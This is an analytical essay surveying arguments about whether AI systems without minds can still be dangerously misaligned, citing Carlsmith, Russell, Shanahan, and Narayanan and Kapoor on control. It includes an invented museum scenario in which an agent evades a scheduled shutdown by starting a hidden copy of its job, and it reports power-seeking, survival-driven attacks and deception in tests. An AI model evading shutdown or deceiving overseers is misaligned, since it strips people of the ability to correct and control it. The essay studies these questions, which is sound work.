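Torres objects that this arithmetic makes real suffering look trivial, and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres also worries that people who believe they are building a utopia and judge actions only by results will permit themselves almost anything to achieve it. Gebru adds that the doctrine suits billionaires because it lets them treat racial discrimination in their own factories as a small matter compared with saving humanity.

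"TESCREAL" is Gebru and Torres's acronym for longtermism and six related movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism. Followers of these movements variously hope to enhance or outgrow the human species, settle space, or do good by careful calculation. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, explains how they trace this cluster through transhumanism to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also argue that some of the eugenics movement's racism and its preoccupation with IQ survive today.

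These objections would apply equally if machines had rich inner lives. They do not rule out extinction as a concern, because even someone who gives future generations no weight has reason to fear an event that would kill the eight billion people already alive. Torres cares about future generations too, and distinguishes long-term thinking from longtermism. An idea's origins in eugenics do not determine whether it is true, but they are a good reason to ask who would decide what counts as a better human being.

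If the critics are right, they undermine the argument that extinction outweighs everything else. Without the 10<sup>58</sup> future people in the calculation, the danger of extinction has to be weighed against present harms like any other risk.

### Who decides, and what gets left out

The pause letter said that society would have to adapt to AI. DAIR's reply said that nobody is obliged to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". It called for giving a say to migrants who meet automated surveillance at borders, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. Gebru told Truthdig that such people need no technical training to take part. A student who wrote to her after being falsely accused of plagiarism knew the accusation was unjust without knowing how the software worked.

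The critics have evidence that people who warn about extinction are influential. Bender and Hanna describe a $580 million investment in the AI company Anthropic, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, whom Gebru links to effective altruism. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, mention that in October 2024 Bengio became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", a claim that does not depend on a theory of machine minds.

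But a narrow group can be right, and extinction would also kill the people that group had not consulted. Bender and Hanna themselves report that civil rights groups attended Schumer's forum along with the technologists. More fundamentally, this argument is about who should decide, and a more representative body might rank loss of control high or low.

Another complaint is that long-term risks draw attention away from present harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI affects today. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender considered toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers. Gebru recalls that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called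 her concerns minuscule compared with his own.

This complaint depends on the distraction hypothesis rather than the deflationary premise, because even a real danger can crowd out other concerns. Price and Connelly consider it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once, but neither their remark nor Hinton's is evidence of whether attention actually shifted.

### Holding the builders responsible

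The DAIR authors wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds "misattributes agency" by treating a product as the one that acted, which obscures the company that made it. As an example, Bender told KQED that people say AI needs enormous amounts of data, when in fact companies collect the data because they want to build something. Gebru told The Markup that humanlike descriptions of language models allow companies to "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". She told TIME that the image of a sentient machine also hides the poorly paid workers behind it.

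In this form the argument draws on the deflationary view, since it includes the claim that the system has no agency to blame. But the conclusion holds without that claim. A tiger has desires on almost anyone's account, yet if it gets out of a zoo and injures a visitor, people still hold the zoo responsible. Employers are commonly held responsible for accidents their delivery drivers cause, even though the drivers understand what they are doing. If a language model turned out to have beliefs and goals, its developer would still be responsible for the harm it caused, having chosen to build it, sell it and connect it to other people's bank accounts.

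The critics' own cases also show that responsibility does not depend on the kind of machine. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because face-recognition software had matched his driving licence to a frame from a video of a theft. The detectives acknowledged the mistake only when Williams held the printed frame beside his face. Saying only that the algorithm misidentified him leaves out the officers, who could have made the same comparison before arresting him.

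Bender and Hanna, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their book, find that in such cases somebody commonly oversells an automated system, people rely on what they have heard about it, and someone gets hurt. In August 2020, British students received exam grades from a formula that used, among other things, the past results of other pupils at their schools. Hundreds of them gathered outside the prime minister's residence in London to curse the algorithm, so they evidently knew that the government was responsible.

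Gebru and Torres argue, in an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces in part, that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They therefore recommend systems with a defined scope. Bridge engineers can check a design against the loads it has to carry, but a company that sells one system for every purpose cannot specify what the system must withstand or where customers should not use it. A more capable system would be even harder to test, because customers would trust it with more kinds of work. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, Gebru and Torres also accuse companies of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

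A reasonable objection to the claim about language is that describing what a system did need not excuse its maker, and is often the first thing an investigator has to do. Someone who reports that an AI agent deleted a customer's files has begun a complaint against the company that supplied it. The people who signed the pause letter talked of nonhuman minds, but they addressed their demand to AI laboratories. The critics give examples of wording that they think shifts blame, but they do not measure whether it makes people blame companies less. This weakens their claim about how language affects the public, but not the principle that companies should answer for their products.

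This is the strongest argument for putting present harms first that does not depend on the deflationary premise. It requires no guesses about anyone's motives and no forecasts, and it still applies when the models improve. The DAIR authors also propose specific remedies. They want companies to document their training data and model designs, disclose when people are dealing with synthetic media, and be accountable for what their products produce.

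| Ground | Does it need the deflationary premise? | What else it depends on | What follows if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems have no minds to go rogue | Yes | Loss of control requires a mind | Misalignment risk is negligible |
| Warnings of doom advertise the product | No, though "con" implies that the warnings are false or insincere | The motives of those who warn | Discount claims from people who profit by them |
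| Claims about the future lack evidence | No | The evidence available at the time | Give forecasts little weight until better evidence appears |
| Longtermist ethics is objectionable | No | A view about how much possible future people count | Extinction no longer outweighs everything else |
| A narrow group sets the agenda | No | Who has money and access | Give more people a say |
| Warnings of doom draw attention from people now being harmed | No | The distraction hypothesis | Shift attention to present harms |
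| Talk of powerful minds moves blame from builders to artefacts | In its original wording; the principle does not | Companies choose what to build and sell | Make companies answer for the harm |

The argument from accountability does not by itself put present harms first. A law that makes a company pay when its chatbot defames someone could also make it pay when its agent empties the wrong account. The same duty would cover larger failures of control, as long as people survived to enforce it. Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. If so, the critics' most durable argument supports rules that many of their opponents also have reason to want.

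## The case that misalignment is dangerous without a mind

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, rejects the first step but shares many of the deflationists' doubts. In a May interview with CNN (2023), he said he had mostly been sceptical of large language models as a route to real intelligence. He said a clever paragraph on a sheet of paper sounds intelligent because an intelligent person wrote it, and he did not know how far a language model was from the sheet of paper. When chief executives asked where they could use one, he suggested any job they currently gave to a psychotic six-year-old. But in the same interview he called the question of whether such systems are conscious "irrelevant" to whether AI endangers humanity.

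### Competence without consciousness

Russell makes the same point in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where he dismisses Hollywood's spontaneously evil machine consciousness as "just silly". He worries instead about AI that becomes very good at achieving something other than what people want. In a 2019 New York Times article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), he wrote that machines "have no objectives of their own" and that people give them their objectives. This is close to line 1 of the deflationary argument, but he draws the opposite conclusion.

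He can do so because his field has usually defined intelligence without mentioning experience. By that definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, so a navigation app that gets a driver to the airport is slightly intelligent. A more capable system achieves its objective more reliably, even when the objective is the wrong one.

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes a more technical version of the argument. Russell says that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, engineers might score a heating controller only on how close the rooms stay to 20 degrees. If burning another hundred litres of fuel brings one room a tenth of a degree closer, the controller burns it, because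 fuel does not appear in the score. The engineers can add fuel use to the score, but then they may find they have left out noise or the life of the boiler.

By 2023 Russell was less sure where a language model's objectives would come from. He told CNN that people write with purposes, and that a system trained to imitate their writing might naturally end up with similar ones, though nobody knew whether any had. This makes his case harder to prove. An engineer can read the heating controller's objective in its code, but a language model's objective, if it has one, came from training and was never written down.

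VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, also separates consciousness from existential risk and thinks that people conflate the two because they confuse consciousness with intelligence. But he too assumes that a dangerous system would have an "objective", so defenders of the position have to explain what an objective is in a system that may want nothing.

### Different targets, the same steps

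The main argument for expecting trouble from a badly chosen objective is *instrumental convergence*, which Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2014. The argument is that some steps help achieve almost any objective. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) repeats their list of such steps: staying in existence, keeping the same objectives, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

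The usual names for these steps, such as "self-preservation", sound like instincts. But Carlsmith also gives a version without them, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A system's behaviour promotes a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. In some new circumstance, gaining or keeping power would promote that outcome.
3. The system's behaviour can be expected to carry over to the new circumstance.
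4. So the system can be expected to gain or keep power there.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument depends mostly on the third line. He adds that the argument is weaker if developers have trained the system to promote the outcome without visibly seeking power.

A simple count shows why the steps suit so many targets. Suppose a system can bring about ten outcomes. Nine require it to keep running, and the tenth is that it switches off immediately. If someone picked one of the ten at random as its target, staying on would serve that target nine times out of ten. Developers do not pick targets at random, and they can try to make "stops when asked" part of the target. The count gives a reason to expect pressure toward staying on, but it cannot show how any particular system will behave.

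Carlsmith's example of the effect is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders scored for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and neither team scored for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. It is hard to see these players as having minds, but they competed for resources because resources affected the score. The experiment is weaker evidence about systems that developers train to behave well, since nobody tried to discourage the players from grabbing the blocks.

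Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker object that plenty of intelligent people have no interest in conquest. Carlsmith replies that what people seek depends on how hard it is to get. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though most would not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company. He also accepts that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim with possible exceptions. For example, a system that runs an electrical grid might wrongly send electricity only to one town during storms without ever trying to obtain more computers or prevent its own removal. He suspects it would be hard to train a system that plans for a bad objective and understands how gaining power would help, but never tries to gain it, though he cites no experiment that settles the question.

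### What counts as a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a system's goals without first settling what is going on inside it. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone facing a chess computer could, in principle, predict its moves from the physics of its circuits (the *physical stance*). A programmer might predict them from how the computer was designed to work (the *design stance*). Most opponents assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, then work out what a good player would do. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. It is worth adopting when it predicts behaviour that the other two could predict only with far more effort.

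Dennett went further and argued that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this way. On his view, it would make little sense to say that an AI agent has no beliefs but acts just as if it did. The case against the first step depends only on the prediction, not on this stronger doctrine. A critic who thinks Dennett was wrong about minds can still use his method to predict a chess computer's next move.

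Carlsmith sets a similar standard for the systems he worries about. A system engages in *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make plans that promote its objectives, and carries them out. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is broad and accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. As a rough test, it should be able to work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and to use the answer in its plans. In both definitions, it is enough for the system to do something so close to planning that the difference does not affect predictions.

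These definitions exclude thermostats and forest fires, which do not plan. They also exclude AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which plans but is not strategically aware because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it selected its output to promote some objective. But several programs that do not qualify separately might qualify together. Carlsmith imagines one that proposes company strategies, another that predicts earnings, a third that predicts whether judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that assigns tasks.

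Bengio and colleagues take the same approach to the abilities that loss of control would require. They define deception, for instance, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and state that their definitions make no assumption about whether AI systems are conscious.

### One command, described twice

Suppose a museum tells an AI agent to convert 40,000 scanned photographs to a new file format by Monday morning. The agent can run commands on the museum's server and read the museum's email. On Saturday the IT manager sends an email saying that all automated jobs will stop at eight that evening for an inspection. The agent then starts a second copy of the job under a name the manager's shutdown program does not check for.

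Described in mental terms, the agent wants to meet the deadline. It reads the email, realises that the manager is about to stop it and believes that it will fail if he does. So it decides to hide a copy where he won't find it.

The same events can be described without those verbs. The software around the language model adds the email to a text that already contains the task and a record of earlier commands. The network then computes probabilities for the next token, one token at a time. Its developers had trained it on thousands of practice tasks by reinforcing the outputs that led to finished work. Many of those outputs got around an obstacle, such as a full disk or a crashed program, so a likely continuation of this text is a command that starts the job under another name. The software runs the command. At eight o'clock the shutdown program stops the original job, and the copy keeps running.

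The second description includes no wants, beliefs or decisions, but there is still a hidden job for the manager to find. The first is shorter and makes it easier to guess that if he finds the copy, there may be another. The second supports the same guess, because the developers reinforced outputs that worked after earlier ones had failed.

The example is invented, and neither description shows that a real agent would behave this way. Good training might make the agent far more likely to write "I've paused the job, please restart it after the inspection." But someone would have to study the training and test the agent to predict its output, and being told that it does not really want anything would help them little.

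### Playing a character with real tools

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) deny in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that chatbots have beliefs or goals of their own, but still consider them potentially dangerous. A chatbot's conversation begins with a hidden text that introduces a character, typically a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. The character can change as the conversation goes on. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that, if forced to choose, it would probably put its own survival above his. Shanahan and colleagues argue that there was "no-one at home" with a life to protect. The training text contains many characters who want to live, including fictional AIs that turn on people to save themselves, and the model was producing what such a character would say.

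They compare the model to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever having chosen an object. When the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

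*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) supports part of this account. The researchers estimated which training passages most influenced a 52-billion-parameter model's output when it talked like a misaligned AI. These passages were largely science fiction about humanlike AI, and many involved a desire for self-preservation. This suggests where the output came from but not how the model produced it. The researchers note that role play could involve anything from stitching phrases together to planning on the character's behalf, though they considered elaborate planning implausible for models at that time.

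Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort in the idea that a language model is only playing a role. If an agent with access to email or a bank account tricks a user into transferring money, the user has lost the money even if the agent was only playing a swindler. They add that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat. This is the clearest counterexample to the first step, because it comes from people who accept most of line 1.

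Their account covers base models, and they say it is unclear whether it holds after reinforcement learning, because the distinction between the performer and the part may start to break down. Lin explains that this might happen because post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than putting a removable filter over a neutral core. A part that developers reinforce often enough therefore becomes the model's usual behaviour. That could make a well-chosen character more dependable or a badly chosen one more persistent.

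### How much a thin notion of goals can predict

An AI agent that keeps retrying until a program works has shown persistence at one kind of task, but it has not shown that it would pursue a single result for months while people tried to stop it. A satellite navigation device can find another road, but nobody expects it to lock the car doors when the driver reaches for the off button, because nothing in it represents the button. Catastrophic loss of control requires something closer to pursuing a goal for months despite resistance. A defender who answers the deflationist with the thin notion of a goal and then predicts that kind of pursuit has switched to a stronger notion. Carlsmith himself lists this shift from weaker to stronger concepts among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead.

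Some writers have used *coherence arguments* to claim that capable systems will come to act as if they were maximising a single score, called a utility function. If a man will pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the apple, a trader can repeat the swaps until he has taken all the man's money. These writers expect capable systems to lose such inconsistencies. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some score. For example, a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximises a score that rewards exactly those twitches. Consistency by itself therefore gives no reason to expect a system to resist being switched off.

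The objection seems right, but it does not refute Carlsmith, who avoids relying on utility functions and says that a randomly twitching robot is not a planner. His reasons for expecting systems to pursue goals over longer periods are practical. People want to automate long tasks, such as running a factory or managing a series of experiments, and training on tasks with many steps may produce systems that act to bring about distant results. These forecasts about companies and training methods are reasonable but less certain than a theorem would have been.

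Another difficulty is that a language model's apparent goals vary with context. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its imaginary authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without identifying their authors. About a third of the articles it produced fitted the first type of author, a third fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. The network had no consistent view across articles, but within an article, a simple program could identify the type of author from the network's internal state 98% of the time. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, 89% of the network's statements were ones that such an author would make.

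Changes in wording can also greatly affect behaviour. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of simulated agents in a world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of runs with the standard instructions, but in only 16.7% when the instructions presented the situation as a game. The other five models never attacked. The published averages imply about six runs per condition, with attacks in five of the standard runs and one of the game runs. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the pattern does not look much like a fixed drive to survive.

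Such variation is evidence against a single hidden agenda that a model pursues in every conversation, but it is less reassuring about a single long run. An agent's instructions usually stay in the text that the software feeds back to the model at each step, so they can keep its behaviour consistent, as the author's type did within each of Andreas's articles. Variation also weakens safety tests, because an agent that behaves well when the task looks like a game may behave differently when it does not.

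In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents still lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also judged that loss of control would require several abilities working together over long periods, but reported that the length of the tasks agents could manage was growing quickly. So the thin notion of a goal is enough to show that a system without a mind can be misaligned, but how far such a system would go depends on its abilities, its training and the access people give it.

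### Whether a cleverer system would choose better goals

Some critics dispute that a very capable system could keep a terrible objective. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. It also cites Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's 2022 paper as one of the few academic works to oppose the extinction argument.

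Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case uses "intelligence" in two senses. To outwit humanity, a system would need human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and reject foolish ones. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow from the two claims together.

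Carlsmith's version largely avoids this problem because it requires only superior performance at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, science and military strategy. He would still have to show that a system could excel at these without the kind of reflection that leads people to revise their goals. He points out that understanding what people want is different from pursuing it. If developers trained agents to collect bananas in a world full of people, the agents might learn exactly what people meant by good behaviour and use that knowledge to get more bananas.

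Whatever its merits, this objection doesn't help a deflationist, because it relies on AI systems understanding moral reasons and changing their aims in response. Someone who thinks language models understand nothing has no grounds for expecting them to recognize that an objective is bad and give it up.

### Which denials would block the first step

People who deny that language models understand may mean any of four things, two of which would not make misalignment less dangerous even if they were true. A model that does not grasp what words mean, in Bender and Koller's sense, can still produce output that starts a hidden job on a server. So can a model with no beliefs, desires or consciousness.

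If systems built from language models did not behave in a goal-directed way, the first step would fail for loss of control. People could simply switch off a misaligned system if it did not keep steering towards a result when they got in its way. More ordinary misalignment would remain, since a chatbot can flatter its users without pursuing anything from one conversation to the next. Limited ability would also make loss of control negligible, because a system that could not manage long tasks or get past basic security could not evade human control for long, but the smaller harms would again remain.

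Agents and recent test results have undermined these two denials, and the two that remain defensible do not support the inference, so the first step fails as a general argument. This does not make catastrophe likely. Carlsmith, who accepts the reasoning about power, put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He called his original estimate subjective and highly unstable. Someone who thinks even 5% is far too high can still argue that the risk is negligible, but would need evidence about behaviour, such as agents that reliably stop when told to, even if that leaves the task unfinished.

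## Those who accept only half of the argument

Well-known public figures defend each of the four combinations of views on whether machines understand and whether misalignment is a serious concern. If doubts about machine understanding usually led people to dismiss misalignment, these figures would fall into just two groups.

| | Treats loss of control as a leading danger | Puts present harms first |
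|---|---|---|
| Thinks language models understand | Geoffrey Hinton said so in a 2023 television interview. He signed that year's statement on extinction and told CNN that the concerns of Gebru and others "aren't as existentially serious" as the danger of AI taking over. | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argued in 2022 that statistics can amount to understanding. In 2023 he co-wrote an essay titled "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk". |
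| Doubts or denies it | Stuart Russell compared a language model's output to a clever paragraph on a sheet of paper in 2023, but thinks AI could endanger humanity. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of language models, signed the pause letter. | Emily Bender wrote with Alex Hanna in 2025 that the models have no understanding. In May 2026 she dismissed AI companies' warnings about their own products. |

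Only Hinton and Bender explicitly rank present harms against misalignment, and Hinton has also said that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. Russell calls the danger of misalignment serious without saying that present harms matter less. Marcus's signature on the pause letter is even weaker evidence of a ranking, because the letter also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and someone could have signed it only out of fear of unreliable products. Most of these statements date from 2022 and 2023, and the people who made them may have changed their minds since.

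Some people do not fit the table. According to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. But someone who dismisses extinction might also think present harms are too small to be a priority. Melanie Mitchell does not fit the table either, because she bases her doubts about extinction on what a superintelligent system would understand.

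### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reach priorities close to Bender's but rely little on claims about what language models understand. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform society as those technologies did, over decades and with people in charge.

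*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) expresses doubt that it is accurate or useful to think of AI as a humanlike intelligence, but its argument doesn't require current models to be incapable. The view it explains covers every kind of AI and doesn't assume that progress will stall, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should affect how many people accept it.

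Their case for slow change distinguishes three stages, each of which takes time: inventing a method, building a product with it, and getting people and organisations to use the product. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

Mistakes cause further delays where they can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help to spot a case before the doctor does.

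Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now two years old, and how much people used the technology is weak evidence of what an AI agent could do unsupervised.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will keep getting more capable, but argue that capability leads to loss of control only if a system also acquires power. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly expect it to acquire power, so they try to align it with people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit how much power AI systems get.

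Most of their methods come from existing engineering. One is *least privilege*, the security principle of giving a program access only to what its task requires. In the invented museum example, this would have let the agent read the photographs and save the new copies, but not read the manager's email or start a job under another name. Engineers can also make a system's actions reversible and add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset limit. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

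Limiting an agent's access is a better answer to Carlsmith and Russell than the claim that machines have no minds. An agent that keeps steering towards a bad result can do little damage if it can't reach anything important. But much of an agent's usefulness depends on its access. An assistant can't answer its user's email without opening it, and a company that wants an agent to manage its servers has to let it run commands on them.

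Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure and regulation to keep companies careful. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. But they admit that these pressures did not keep social media companies careful. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty car, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done.

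They also doubt that a company would give much power to a dangerously literal-minded system. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. This seems right for systems that fail openly, but a system that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

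Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. They may be right, but this is a forecast about how well detection will keep up.

### What makes a risk speculative

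Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk *speculative* if it might turn out to be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different because its probability mostly reflects events that no amount of measurement could predict.

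The distinction is useful, but it concerns the kind of uncertainty, not the size of the risk. A 2% chance is 200,000 times the 1 in 10 million threshold that Price and Connelly suggested for dangers to the whole species. Astronomers also responded to the asteroid by watching it closely. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with at least that response, since they make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

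Scott Alexander, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, disputes both parts of their safety argument in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He denies that control is enough without alignment, and that policymakers can classify some risks as speculative and then give them low priority.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press become far more important than the catastrophic risks. These harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. The ranking therefore depends on whether ordinary methods of control work, and someone who thought language models understood everything they read could accept it.

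### The 2026 update

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but rejected their views on safety. He thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that their economic and safety arguments were always separate. Slow adoption explains why jobs change gradually, but it does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without reorganising a company first. With misuse, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

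The reply deals only with misuse, but the same reasoning applies to misalignment. An agent that escaped its developer's control would not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to change their working habits either. Developers also let agents run programs during training and testing, before any customer has adopted them. Slow adoption might keep agents away from power stations for some years, but otherwise the case against catastrophic misalignment has to depend on the methods of control.

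Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to counter misuse through *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They therefore want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

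Narayanan and Kapoor point out that society has absorbed superhuman tools before. For years, automated programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect another rough transition and call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, because hospitals will be no safer until someone does the work of making them more resilient.

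They also think some policies require choosing between the two views. Transparency helps under either view, but spreading powerful models widely does not. It would reduce the concentration of power that worries them most, but it would also make a superintelligent system harder to contain if one ever appeared.

### Present harms that add up

Other researchers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk. In "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division into two camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between their concerns. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in "Beyond Near- and Long-Term" (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For example, a government might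 use today's face recognition to suppress all opposition for generations. Neither label fits that danger, because the technology already exists but the effects would be extreme and lasting.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces such connections in more detail. Dori-Hacohen is the computer scientist who later objected to the pause letter's use of her work. An *existential risk factor* makes a catastrophe that destroys humanity's prospects more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it may not cause one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

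AI can make a catastrophe more likely without having goals or escaping anyone's control. Suppose two nuclear powers have a 1% chance of going to war in a given decade, and AI-generated propaganda raises it to 1.2%. The AI would have added to the risk even if it did exactly what its users asked.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe ways that present AI could add to existential risk. In one, governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may neglect safety and find it harder to cooperate on other dangers. Another involves the power of technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search service. States can also use AI surveillance to gain power over their own citizens. The harms in these examples are well documented, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe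 most of the later steps toward existential risk as conceivable or plausible. They do not estimate how much present AI could add to that risk.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. *Decisive* risk comes from an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence. *Accumulative* risk builds up gradually, as AI creates severe vulnerabilities and erodes economic and political institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor note that her account of accumulative risk still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about the ordinary course of capitalism. They also think accumulated harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

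If accumulative risk is real, someone could put present harms first because of existential risk. They could agree with Bender about language models and with DAIR about regulating companies, and still count extinction among their reasons.

### What surveys of researchers show

The views of a few public figures don't show how often these beliefs go together. The best evidence on beliefs about whether language models understand language comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Its results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible.

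About half of the respondents (51%) thought that some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Separately, 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Researchers who thought models could understand were also more likely to think that recent work was progress towards artificial general intelligence. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two sets of answers rank people identically. Belief in understanding was a weaker predictor of fear of catastrophe, and a poor one. That correlation is not among the 20 strongest between questions from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28, so it cannot have been much stronger than that.

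Differences between groups show the same pattern. Women were less likely than men to think that text-only models could understand language (37% versus 58%), but 46% of women found a catastrophe plausible, which was above the survey average.

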